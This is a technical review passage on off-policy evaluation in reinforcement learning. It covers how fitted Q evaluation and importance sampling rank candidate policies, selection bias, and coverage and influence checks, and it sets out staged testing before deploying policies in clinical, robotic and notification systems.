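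*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) also reports the mean maximum rank violation, which reflects the size of ranking mistakes. For each policy, it takes the largest gap in true value between that policy and any other that the estimates rank in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these gaps. The mean is 0.8 for the second row and 5.6 for the fourth.

### Rankings on simulated control tasks

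In their 2020 study of critics and FQE, Paine and colleagues also measured rankings. Their ten tasks included simple control problems, a robot arm, and a humanoid with 56 degrees of freedom that the policy controlled from camera images. Of the 256 policies per task, 64 were trained to imitate the recorded actions, and 128 came from critic-regularised regression, which also imitates them but favours those that the critic scores highly. The other 64 came from D4PG, which doesn't constrain the policy to stay near the data.

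For the two imitation-based algorithms, FQE's rank correlation was above 0.9 on most tasks, and regret@5 was often close to zero. On the humanoid tasks, the correlation was low for D4PG's policies and for all the policies together. Unequal biases would produce this pattern. FQE's errors are small for policies near the data, but D4PG's policies depart from the data by different amounts, so their errors vary. One group of overrated policies is enough to make the combined ranking inaccurate.

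Paine and colleagues used the same FQE settings for every task. They tested the effect of changing only the number of gradient steps, which made little difference except on one pole-balancing task, where FQE eventually diverged for D4PG policies. They left open how to choose the other settings. Miyaguchi objects that using FQE to tune a policy learner creates a second tuning problem, and sees no reason why it should be easier than the first. The held-out tests for Q-functions described earlier are attempts to solve that second problem.

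*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) introduced the DOPE benchmark, which tests rankings under good and poor coverage. In the first of its two domains, the data came from agents that were still learning, so they covered many situations, and the candidate policies were trained on those same data. In the second, the data came from sources such as random behaviour, human demonstrations and experts, while the candidates were trained separately online. Rank correlation was 0.69 in the first domain and 0.25 in the second. Both the data and the origin of the candidates changed, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

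The next table compares a distributional version of FQE with importance sampling on four of the nine tasks in the first domain. Errors are in units of discounted return, with $\gamma=0.995$.

| Task | FQE, error | FQE, rank correlation | Importance sampling, error | Importance sampling, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning an object with a finger | 10.2 | 0.94 | 90.1 | −0.45 |
| Two-legged walking | 27.6 | 0.89 | 67.2 | 0.38 |
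| Humanoid running | 32.4 | 0.74 | 27.9 | 0.91 |
| Inserting a peg | 12.7 | −0.23 | 12.8 | −0.25 |

FQE's error on the peg task was less than half its error on the walking task, but its ranking of the peg-task policies was worse than random. Importance sampling had one of the best rankings on the humanoid task, although its median rank correlation over the nine tasks was −0.17. The median was 0.69 for this version of FQE and 0.90 for the best method, an autoregressive model of the environment.

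FQE and this model also failed in different ways. On tasks where FQE ranked policies less accurately than the model, it severely overestimated poor policies. On tasks where the model ranked them less accurately, it gave all the policies similar values. FQE's failure is more dangerous for an analyst who deploys the top policy, because it can consistently rank a poor policy first.

In the second domain, one version of FQE had the lowest absolute error and regret@1, but importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator had higher rank correlations. On tasks where a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze, only importance sampling had a rank correlation consistently above zero.

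### Ranking treatment policies at lower cost

Tang and Wiens tested rankings on their sepsis simulator in 2021. They trained 96 policies with different network sizes, learning rates and training lengths, then estimated their values on a separate validation set of 10,000 episodes. They repeated this ten times.

| Method | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| FQE | 0.89 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 |
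| Learned model of the environment | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust, using FQE | 0.64 |
| Policy learner's own values, or TD error | below 0.3 |

The learned model estimated values close to zero for almost every policy but ranked the policies fairly well. The doubly robust estimator ranked them worse than either of the methods it combines. Regret@5 was close to zero for all four evaluation methods, so the best policy, or one almost as good, was usually among the five that each method ranked highest.

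FQE must be rerun for each policy, so evaluating 96 policies with 20 rounds each requires 1,920 regressions. Importance weighting needs only one model of the behaviour policy for all 96. Tang and Wiens therefore proposed using weighted importance sampling to shortlist policies, then FQE to choose among them. A shortlist of 24 needs 480 regressions, and it gave regret no higher than running FQE on the full set.

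With only 500 validation episodes, the two-stage method no longer matched FQE, possibly because noisy importance weights led to good policies being dropped from the shortlist. The main experiments also favoured all the methods, because the behaviour policy chose treatments uniformly at random, which clinicians don't do, and episodes had at most 20 steps. Regret was slightly higher with data from a near-optimal policy that explored less.

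### How well have rankings held up since?

In 2026, *DT²* tested FQE on six simulated control tasks, with six candidate policies for each. FQE's average rank correlation ranged from 0.76 to 0.94. But each candidate had generated a sixth of the data, so the log included the actions that every policy depended on.

In *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*, Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) report much worse results on two Atari games, Breakout and Seaquest. They trained policies with conservative Q-learning on half of a sample of one million transitions and used the other half to choose among the policies. Neither FQE nor a method based on Bellman errors consistently beat choosing a policy at random. The researchers did not control coverage in these experiments, and FQE's choices varied greatly between random seeds.

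A method can also rank policies well for one objective and badly for another. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) compares estimates of several objectives in a small test environment. One estimator had a rank correlation of 0.98 for ordinary rewards but 0.09 for exploration, while another had 1.00 for both.

In robotics, several teams now run policies inside learned simulators, a model-based form of the direct method. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports that its ranking of eight policies had a rank correlation of 0.970 with RoboArena, a leaderboard of real-robot tests. A perfect ranking of eight policies with two neighbours swapped would score 0.976, so this ranking was almost perfect. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* reports simulated success rates that differed from the real ones by an average of 2.41 percentage points,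 and its only ranking error was a tie between two policies whose real success counts differed by one.

*AnyRank* (2026) found weaker agreement for seven policies from RoboArena. The overall correlation with real performance was high, but only because of one outlier. Neither 20 held-out evaluations nor a learned simulator ranked the other six policies well. Even with rank correlation, one policy that is easy to place can hide poor ranking of the others. If an estimator ranks six policies at random but correctly places a seventh last, its average rank correlation is 0.375 across all seven, compared with 0 for the six alone.

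Measures that take less computation than a value estimate have a mixed record. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a comparison of six robot checkpoints in which accuracy at predicting recorded actions had a correlation of only 0.308 with real success, while a carefully matched simulator had a correlation of 0.924. The survey also describes a test of SoftOPC, a score that compares Q-values in successful episodes with the average Q-value. Across 15 grasping models, SoftOPC had a rank correlation of 0.94 with real success, against 0.48 for TD error. On the simulated tasks of Paine and colleagues, however, SoftOPC generally ranked policies less well than FQE's average value at the initial states did.

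### Do FQE's biases cancel between policies?

*DT²* argues that FQE's biases tend to cancel when an analyst compares two policies, so that rankings can be right even when the values are wrong. It offers no proof. Bellman error telescoping shows when this should happen. If $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the fitted Q-functions of policies A and B, the difference between their biases is

$$b_A-b_B=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\mathbb E_{d^A}\big[f_A-\mathcal T^A f_A\big]-\mathbb E_{d^B}\big[f_B-\mathcal T^B f_B\big]\Big).$$

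The biases cancel if both policies have the same average Bellman error over the states and actions they visit. Two checkpoints from late in the same training run may nearly meet this condition, but a cautious policy and one that takes unrecorded actions generally will not.

The clinic that treated no unstable patients illustrates both cases. Suppose each network fits the recorded transitions perfectly and assigns a value of 2 to treating an unstable patient.

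| Policy | True value | Estimate | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat unstable patients only | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Never treat | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Treat everyone | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The same gap in the data affects both policies that treat unstable patients, so most of the bias cancels when they are compared, and FQE ranks the two correctly. The estimate for the policy that never treats lacks this bias, so FQE ranks treating everyone above never treating, although treating everyone is the worst of the three.

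Even the first and third policies, which share the gap, have different biases. The invented value is 2 for both, but patients who become stable go on to earn rewards under the first policy but not under the third.

Sampling errors cancel more reliably, provided the policies take similar actions and the analyst evaluates them on the same log, as in the earlier bootstrap example. The good rankings in *DT²* are consistent with cancellation, but they don't show whether errors cancel when coverage differs between policies. *DT²* warns that poor coverage can bias FQE's estimates.

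### When does choosing need fewer data than evaluating?

Choosing a policy is never much harder than evaluating all the candidates. If every estimate is within 5 of the true value, the policy with the highest estimate has a true value within 10 of the best candidate's. In a typical bound, the number of records needed is proportional to $\log(2K/\delta)$ for $K$ candidates and a failure probability of $\delta$. At $\delta=0.05$, going from 10 candidates to 1,000 requires only about 77% more data.

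Choosing the best policy can be much easier if it is far ahead of the others. If two policies are worth 100 and 80, errors below 10 in their estimated values guarantee the correct ranking. If they are worth 100 and 99, the errors must be below 0.5 for the same guarantee, which takes 400 times as many records when errors shrink with the square root of the sample size. If all the candidates have the same value, no data are needed, because any choice is correct.

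Liu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, ranking policies is no easier than estimating their values. They turn any method for choosing between policies into a method for evaluating one. Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the value of a policy, which lies between 0 and 100. The analyst adds a new first step with two options. One ends the episode with a known reward of 50, and the other starts the original problem under that policy. A method that chooses correctly between these options shows whether the policy is worth more than 50. If it is, the analyst repeats the comparison with a reward of 75, and otherwise with 25. Seven comparisons narrow the value to a range of less than 1.

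In the worst case, choosing a policy is therefore as hard as evaluating one. Liu and colleagues show that for $A$ actions, $H$ steps and an allowed loss of $\varepsilon$, the number of episodes needed can grow at least in proportion to $A^{H-1}/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. With two actions and 20 steps, $A^{H-1}$ is about 524,000.

Selection by Bellman error can need fewer data than FQE under stronger assumptions. Each candidate policy comes with the Q-function from its training, and the analyst picks the one that comes closest to satisfying the Bellman equation for an optimal policy. With enough data, the chosen policy's loss is at most

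$$2H\sqrt{C\,(\varepsilon_{\text{sub}}+\varepsilon_{\text{est}})}.$$

Here $C$ measures coverage, which must include an optimal policy as well as the candidates. $\varepsilon_{\text{sub}}$ is the smallest mean squared Bellman error of any candidate, and $\varepsilon_{\text{est}}$ is the error in estimating it. Only $\varepsilon_{\text{est}}$ shrinks with more data. With $H=10$, $C=4$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{sub}}=0.01$, the bound is at least 4 however much data is available, while returns cannot exceed 10 if each reward is at most 1.

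This method can also reject an optimal policy. Multiplying the optimal Q-function by 100 doesn't change which action has the highest value, so the policy stays optimal, but the Bellman error becomes very large.

Liu and colleagues estimate the Bellman error in random environments by fitting a regression that predicts it directly. They tune the regression by ordinary validation, as in Supervised Bellman Validation, which predicts the Bellman update instead. If a candidate is nearly right, its Bellman error is close to zero everywhere, so a small network can learn the error from few records.

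On two simple control tasks and their randomised versions, this method often had lower regret than FQE when data were scarce. FQE did very well when the data covered all the candidates. Its failures often came from one highly overestimated policy, so the researchers also tried using FQE to pick ten policies and Bellman error to choose among them, which did consistently well.

### Why the chosen policy's estimate is too high

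Suppose ten policies all have a true value of 100, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 10. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the ten averages about 115 because picking the highest favors estimates with positive errors, as it does when picking among training checkpoints. An analyst who reports the winning policy's estimate will therefore usually overstate that policy's value.

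This selection bias is smaller when the policies share much of their error, because shared error raises or lowers all the estimates together. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.9, the expected excess falls from 15 to about 5.

Fresh data can remove the part that comes from sampling. The analyst chooses a policy using one portion of the log and estimates its value using another. In the example, the second estimate averages 100 because its errors are independent of the choice. However, halving the log raises the standard deviation of each estimate from 10 to about 14, which makes the choice less reliable.

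Bias from the function class or from missing data remains, because a new log from the same behaviour policy has the same gaps. Suppose half of the error variance in the example comes from sampling and half from biases that differ between policies. Sampling error then accounts for half of the winner's expected excess of 15.4, and bias for the rest. Fresh data remove the part due to sampling error, but the new estimate still averages 107.7 because choosing the highest estimate favours policies that FQE overrates.

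If the policies were also trained on the log, the analyst needs to split it into three parts, one for training, one for choosing a policy and one for the final estimate. Tang and Wiens used separate data for training and choosing. Paine and colleagues used the same data for training and for FQE, so chance patterns that shaped a policy could also raise its estimated value. The final estimate avoids selection bias only if the analyst uses the third part once, because choosing another policy after a disappointing result brings the bias back.

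### How risky is the shortlist?

Analysts often use offline estimates only to pick a shortlist for online trials. Regret@k counts the best policy on the list and ignores the harm that the others might do during those trials. Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation*, proposed a measure that includes both, which they also built into their software package SCOPE-RL. It adapts the Sharpe ratio, which finance uses to compare an investment's return with its risk:

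$$\text{SharpeRatio@}k=\frac{\text{best@}k-J(\pi_b)}{\text{std@}k}.$$

Here best@k is the true value of the best policy on the shortlist, $J(\pi_b)$ is the value of the behaviour policy, and std@k is the standard deviation of the true values on the shortlist.

Suppose the behaviour policy is worth 5. A shortlist with values of 10, 9 and 8 has a ratio of $5/0.82=6.1$, while one with values of 10, 9 and 1 has a ratio of $5/4.03=1.2$. Both shortlists contain the best policy, but the second would expose some users to a policy much worse than the current one.

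Kiyohara and colleagues give an example of two estimators with the same mean squared error, the same rank correlation (0.413) and zero regret@1. One underestimates good policies and the other overestimates bad ones. Only the second puts bad policies on its shortlist, and it has the lower SharpeRatio. On seven simulated tasks with ten runs each, SharpeRatio@5 and rank correlation disagreed about the best estimator in 36 of the 70 runs.

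The ratio can give the same score to shortlists with very different gains over the behaviour policy. A shortlist with values of 5.5, 5.4 and 5.3 scores 6.1, the same as the one with 10, 9 and 8, because the gains and the risk term shrink by the same factor. The ratio can also favour risky selection. In another example from Kiyohara and colleagues, a cautious estimator scores higher than random selection when the behaviour policy is poor, but lower when that policy is already good, because only random selection is then likely to find a better one. Reporting best@k and the worst value on the shortlist alongside the ratio would show both problems.

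## What should be checked before a policy is deployed?

*Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) describes off-policy estimates as generally too unreliable for choosing which policy to deploy. A series of checks can expose many bad estimates before the policy affects anyone, though no single check makes the estimates reliable. The table lists the checks, starting with those that need only the logged data.

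| Check | What it can rule out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the behaviour policy's value and compare it with observed returns | Coding mistakes, misread episode endings, a model that fails even on familiar actions | Errors on actions and states that only the candidate reaches |
| Estimate a second logged policy's value without using its data | Methods that cannot extrapolate that far | Errors for candidates further from the data |
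| Repeat in a simulator with known values | Methods that fail even on clean data | Faults in the real records |
| Check the feasible range and vary seeds, architectures and training length | Divergence and unfinished training | Errors that every run shares |
| Measure coverage of actions and states | Estimates that rest on extrapolation | Unrecorded reasons for past decisions |
| Inspect influential records | Dependence on a few faulty or unusual records | Records that do not exist |
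| Run the policy silently | Missing inputs and impossible actions | The outcomes of its actions |
| Run a randomised trial, then a staged rollout | A clearly worse policy | Rare harms and later changes |

### Tests with known answers

The average observed return in the log estimates the behaviour policy's value, so it can be used to check FQE. The analyst runs FQE on part of the log, using the recorded next actions in its targets, and compares the result with the average return in the rest. If the returns of 400 held-out episodes have a standard deviation of 20, their average has a standard error of 1, and a gap of 8 between the two estimates is far too large to attribute to chance in those episodes.

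The FQE estimate and the recorded return must cover the same period. Wang, Bowden and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation*, point out that robot trials usually stop at a time limit, so the data do not distinguish failures from unfinished attempts. The policy in the earlier example is worth 100 because it earns 1 at every step forever. If the records stopped after 100 steps, they would show a return of only 63, and a correct FQE estimate would seem 37 too high. Starting FQE from zero and running it for exactly 100 rounds makes the comparison fair, as long as the analyst does not treat the time limit as the end of the episode.

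The behaviour policy is also the easiest policy to evaluate, because the data come from running it. FQE can pass a check on that policy and still rank other policies badly, as a simulation in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* shows. In the simulation, a shop offers each customer one of six discounts, and customers come to expect discounts like those it offered before. The task is to rank six pricing policies. FQE met the required standard on each log's own behaviour policy, which was an average error of at most 0.05 and an error below 0.20 in every run. Its estimates also stayed stable when training lasted twice as long. Yet its rank correlation with the true values was −0.04 on a log of random discounts and −0.33 on a log from the shop's current policy.

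The random log contained every action but not every state. The best policy offers no discounts, so customers stop expecting them. In 75% of this policy's state visits, customers' discount expectations were lower than in 99% of the random log. FQE underestimated the policy's value by 0.23, a large error given that the true values of all six policies spanned only 0.34. A log of the same size from seven past pricing policies covered these states, and the rank correlation between estimated and true values rose to 0.70.

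If the log contains data from more than one policy, the analyst can run a harder test by removing all of one policy's data, estimating that policy's value from the rest of the log, and comparing the estimate with its observed returns. The log from seven pricing policies would allow seven such tests. Passing is relevant to the candidate only if the withheld policy differs from the remaining data about as much as the candidate does. If the withheld policy ran in another year or hospital, a mismatch may also be due to differences between patients.

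A simulator can supply many more policies whose true values are known. The analyst generates a log with the same size and similar gaps as the real one, then runs the same code with the same settings to see whether the estimate matches the true value. Failing this test is a strong reason to distrust the real estimate, but passing is weaker evidence in its favor, because simulated records usually lack the recording errors and hidden influences of real ones.

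### Range, stability and coverage

An estimate outside the feasible range is wrong even if it passes every other test. If the estimate is within the range, the analyst should repeat the fit with several seeds, at least two architectures and twice the training length. If the estimate changes a lot, that is a reason to reject it, but the pricing simulation shows that a stable estimate can still rank policies badly.

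Coverage needs separate measurements for actions and states. For actions, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IntelliLung*, trained a model of how likely each combination of patient state and ventilator settings was in their data, then averaged the log-likelihood of a policy's chosen settings over the recorded patient states. This score detected a problem that simple plots missed, because a setting that is common overall can be very unusual for a particular patient. The overall distribution of tidal volume, the amount of air per breath, looked similar for clinicians and a learned policy, but the tidal-volume scores were −11.77 for one learned policy and −167.77 for another.

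The score uses only recorded states, so it cannot show whether the policy would lead patients into new ones. On the random log in the pricing simulation, such a score would look good for every policy. To check the states, an analyst can estimate density ratios or run the policy in a fitted model and compare the states it reaches with those in the log. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* also suggests ridge leverage scores, which measure how far a feature vector extends beyond the recorded ones, and advises against deployment while coverage is poor. The analyst should look at the worst-covered patients as well as the average, because the average can hide a small group with no comparable records.

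### Which records drive the estimate?

Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, measure how much the estimate $\hat v$ changes when the analyst removes one transition $j$:

$$\tilde I_j=\frac{|\hat v_{-j}-\hat v|}{|\hat v|}.$$

In the two-state clinic's log, 50 of 100 treated unstable patients recovered. Removing one recovery lowers the estimated policy value from 1 to 0.997, so that record has an influence of 0.3%. If the log had only two treated unstable patients, one of whom recovered, removing the recovery would lower the estimate to 0.5, an influence of 50%.

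Refitting FQE once per record would take too long on a large log, so Gottesman and colleagues derived exact shortcuts for linear models and for models that average nearby records. They flag influential transitions, which in their tests meant those with an influence above 5%, and a medical expert judges whether each is typical. If an influential transition leads to a state where no similar record contains the target policy's action, Gottesman and colleagues conclude that the log cannot be used to evaluate the policy.

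In tests on a simulator of tumour growth, the estimate was within 1% of the true value when no transitions were flagged as influential. The error was 8% when the flagged transitions were typical of the treatment and 23% when they came from atypical patients. It was 38% in a case where an influential sequence led to a state without comparable data.

On intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure, the method flagged 6 of 6,863 transitions. One, with an influence of 29%, showed a sudden, untreated drop in blood pressure in an otherwise stable patient. An intensive-care doctor judged the drop to be either a measurement error or a brief, harmless episode. Another flagged transition appeared to have the wrong treatment time. After the researchers corrected these records, neither transition exceeded the threshold.

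The analyst should decide on such corrections without considering whether they raise the candidate's value. Which episodes are most influential also depends on the estimator, and three versions of importance sampling gave different sets on the same simulated log. A log with no treated unstable patients may have no influential records, even though the network's most important estimate, the value of treating unstable patients, has no records to support it.

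### An invented release decision

In a hypothetical example, a hospital's current policy has an average observed return of 50, with a standard error of 1. FQE estimates that policy's value at 58 and a candidate's at 62. FQE's error may differ between the two policies, so subtracting the current policy's error of about 8 from the candidate's estimate, to get 54, would not be a reliable correction.

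But the two policies can have different biases. A policy's bias is the average Bellman error over the situations it visits, divided by $1-\gamma$ (by Bellman error telescoping). Suppose $\gamma=0.99$ and the Bellman error is 0.05 for mildly ill patients and 0.2 for severely ill ones. Under the current policy, patients are severely ill 20% of the time, so the average Bellman error is 0.08 and the bias is 8. The table shows what happens if the candidate policy changes that share.

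| Time severely ill under the candidate | Average Bellman error | Bias | True value if the estimate is 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.065 | 6.5 | 55.5 |
| 20% | 0.08 | 8 | 54 |
| 60% | 0.14 | 14 | 48 |

Subtracting 8 is correct only in the second row. In the third row, the candidate is worse than the current policy. Even this calculation assumes that FQE makes the same errors for both policies, although it fits a separate Q-function for each.

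The candidate is better than the current policy only if the bias in its estimate is below 12, and the three numbers don't limit that bias. The hospital should therefore keep its current policy and not start a trial yet. The analyst first needs to find out why FQE overestimates the current policy, which may be due to time limits or a poor function class, and then rerun both evaluations. The hospital also lacks a test on a withheld policy, a measure of the candidate's coverage, a review of influential records and an interval for the difference between the two policies.

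If the repaired method puts the current policy at 50.5 and the candidate at 51, most of the apparent gain has disappeared. If the candidate instead stays at 60, the case for a trial is much stronger, provided the other checks also turn out well.

### Errors that every estimator can share

Estimators can all give the same wrong value if the log leaves out something that influenced past decisions. The economics survey describes a 2015 example with two slot machines, where unrecorded conditions affect both which machine a gambler chooses and which one pays out. Gamblers win 15% of the time on the machine they choose, but would win 45% of the time on the other. If half of them naturally choose each machine, a policy of always playing the first would win 30% of the time, not the 15% seen in the log.

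The log shows a 15% win rate on the first machine, so FQE, importance weighting and the doubly robust estimator all give 15% for this policy. They also pass the test on the behaviour policy, because the gamblers did win 15% of the time. More records would not help. A second logged policy that assigned machines by coin toss would reveal the error, since its players would have won 30% of the time.

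The environment can also change after the log ends. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, note that society, digital health technology and people's responses to an intervention can all change within a few years. In the two-state clinic, the target policy's value falls from 1 to 0.8 if 90% of patients arrive unstable instead of 75%. An analyst who knows the new mix of patients can correct for it by reweighting the initial states. The value also falls to 0.8 if treatment starts to work half as often, but the old log contains no evidence of that change. Fitting on earlier years and testing on later ones can show whether the environment was stable in the past, but not whether it will remain stable.

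The reward may leave out a harm. In the clinic, each patient receives an average of one treatment under the target policy, after discounting. Suppose each treatment has a 1% chance of causing an injury that should count as −50, and the injury doesn't affect later rewards or recovery. The policy's value then falls from 1 to 0.5, the same as for never treating anyone. If the reward ignores injuries, even accurate estimates will be higher for the target policy than for never treating. Even if injuries are recorded, there is a 37% chance that a log of 100 treatments contains none.

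An analyst can run FQE separately on each recorded outcome, such as injuries, costs or time in hospital, instead of using one combined reward. The choice of reward can greatly change what a high value means. In the ventilation study, Q-values from a reward based on ventilator-free days and safe ranges had a correlation of 0.37 with how well patients stayed within the safe ranges. The correlation was 0.04 when a survival reward replaced the one for ventilator-free days.

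Errors in reward labels have a similar effect. Deng and colleagues used an AI model to judge from the final camera image whether a robot had completed its task. The model was right 97.4% of the time on their additional simulated runs. Suppose only 3% of logged attempts succeed and the model is equally accurate on successes and failures. It would then label 5.4% of attempts as successes, and every estimator would use those labels.

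### What recent applications checked

Yousuf and colleagues filtered their ventilation checkpoints by coverage, then chose those with the highest FQE values. The filter mattered, as the results show. Higher values are better in both columns.

| Policy | FQE estimate | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −8.83 | not given |
| Implicit Q-learning | −6.90 | −0.38 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −5.42 | −28.53 |
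| Ensemble method (EDAC) | −3.02 | −38.13 |

The learned policies with higher estimates had worse coverage. The filter kept the best-covered 10% of checkpoints for each algorithm, so it could still keep badly covered ones if an algorithm had nothing better. Yousuf and colleagues thought clinicians would be more likely to adopt the implicit Q-learning policy, despite its lower estimate. The clinicians' figure is also an FQE estimate, and an analyst could test it against observed returns. The study was retrospective, so no patient outcomes under the learned policies have confirmed their estimated values. The project planned a prospective study in Germany, Spain and Poland.

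Bansal and Sharma (2025) reported weighted importance sampling and FQE estimates side by side in *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care*. The table shows these estimates when survival and length of stay have equal weight.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | FQE |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | 0.883 | 0.546 |
| Decision transformer | 0.881 | 0.575 |
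| Adaptive Pareto Q-learning | 0.874 | 0.255 |
| Conditioned Pareto Q-learning | 0.714 | 0.323 |
| Double deep Q-network | 0.664 | 0.571 |
| Imitation of clinicians | 0.475 | 0.565 |

The two rankings have a correlation of −0.09, so they are almost unrelated. FQE's confidence intervals were at most 0.002 wide in this comparison, far smaller than the differences between its estimates and the other estimator's. The imitation policy can help show which estimate is further off, because its value should be close to the clinicians' average observed return if it copies them accurately. Bansal and Sharma report no outcomes for patients treated under any of the policies, so neither ranking has been confirmed.

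Robotics researchers can more easily test a policy's performance by running it. On the longest set of simulated tasks, where FQE's average error was about 6%, Deng and colleagues found an error of 54.4% for the best learned simulator. On a real robot arm, FQE's estimates were also closer to the actual returns than those of learned simulators, but that comparison doesn't show how accurate the estimates would be on other robots or tasks.

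Notification systems have gone furthest in connecting offline estimates to live tests. Horizon, a platform that Facebook described in 2019, records the probability of each decision to send or drop a notification. It runs six estimators on the log, including direct, importance-weighted and doubly robust ones, to decide which policies to test online. According to the economics survey, the live comparison was neutral at first and improved as the system retrained each day on its own data. The later gains therefore came from updated policies and don't confirm the original offline estimate.

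At LinkedIn, Yuan (2022, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications*) used a form of importance sampling that weights states to evaluate policies and tune their settings, then launched a successful policy online. The launch supports the overall process but does not measure the estimate's error. *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares two policies more directly. The live test agreed with the offline evaluation about the direction of the difference, with 0.35% more sessions and fewer notifications. This does not confirm the predicted values, and an offline evaluation no better than a coin toss would get the direction of a single comparison right half the time.

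### From offline estimate to full release

A cautious release rule uses a lower bound on the improvement over the current policy instead of the estimate itself. If $\hat\Delta$ is the estimated improvement, $\text{SE}$ its standard error and $B$ an allowance for bias, a one-sided 95% rule requires

$$\hat\Delta-1.645\,\text{SE}-B>0.$$

Suppose the estimated improvement is 4 with a standard error of 1.5. Without an allowance for bias, the lower bound is 1.5 and the candidate passes. If tests on withheld policies suggest that the bias in such an estimate could be as large as 3, the bound becomes −1.5 and the candidate fails. The size of the allowance is a judgement, because the withheld policies may be easier to evaluate than the candidate.

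The analyst should also set the rule for passing before seeing the results and account for the number of candidates. If 20 policies are exactly as good as the current one and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes a rule set at 95% confidence is 64%. A policy that passes should go to the next stage of testing, not to full release.

The next stage can be silent running, in which the candidate policy receives live inputs and records what it would do while the current policy stays in control. This can reveal missing measurements, slow responses and impossible actions. Experts can also review cases where the two policies disagree. Silent running cannot show what the candidate's actions would have led to, because the patient or user experiences only the current policy's actions.

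A small randomised trial can measure those outcomes without relying on a value model, and random assignment removes the hidden influences that biased the estimates in the slot-machine example. If returns have a standard deviation of 20, a trial needs about 390 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 4 at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting an improvement of 1 requires about 6,300 per group. Rare harms are harder to detect. If the candidate policy seriously harms one patient in 1,000, a group of 390 has a 68% chance of containing no such case.

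When one person's treatment affects others, as when drivers compete for the same passengers, a test can alternate policies over time instead of assigning individuals to them separately. DeepMind's cooling controller BCOOLER alternated with the existing controller on different days for about three months in each of two facilities. After accounting for weather, the energy savings were 9% and 13%. This design works best when one day's decisions have little effect on the next.

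Live testing can also include several candidate policies. Bozkurt and colleagues divide a limited number of live interactions between measuring policies and improving them, and favour the policies with the highest plausible future performance. They found that further training sometimes made a policy worse, so each updated policy needs its own checks, including routine updates in a system that retrains daily.

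If the trial goes well, a staged rollout increases the share of people the policy affects. Each stage must last long enough for delayed outcomes to appear. A rollout that starts at 1% and doubles every day reaches everyone within a week, before any 30-day outcomes are available. A small rollout can also miss effects that appear only at full scale, such as customers across a market learning to wait for discounts.

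Before the first stage, the team should write down its stopping rules, including which harms would stop the rollout, how many cases are too many, and who has the authority to stop it. Repeated checks need stricter thresholds. If two policies are equally good and the team tests for a difference at the 5% level five times, at evenly spaced points, the chance of at least one false finding is about 14%. The team may accept some false alarms about harm so that it can stop early, but a false finding of benefit could lead it to adopt a useless policy permanently.

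The old system should remain ready to take over. BCOOLER, for example, returned control to the existing controller when it found no safe action. Recording the probability of every action during the rollout also gives analysts better data for evaluating the next policy.
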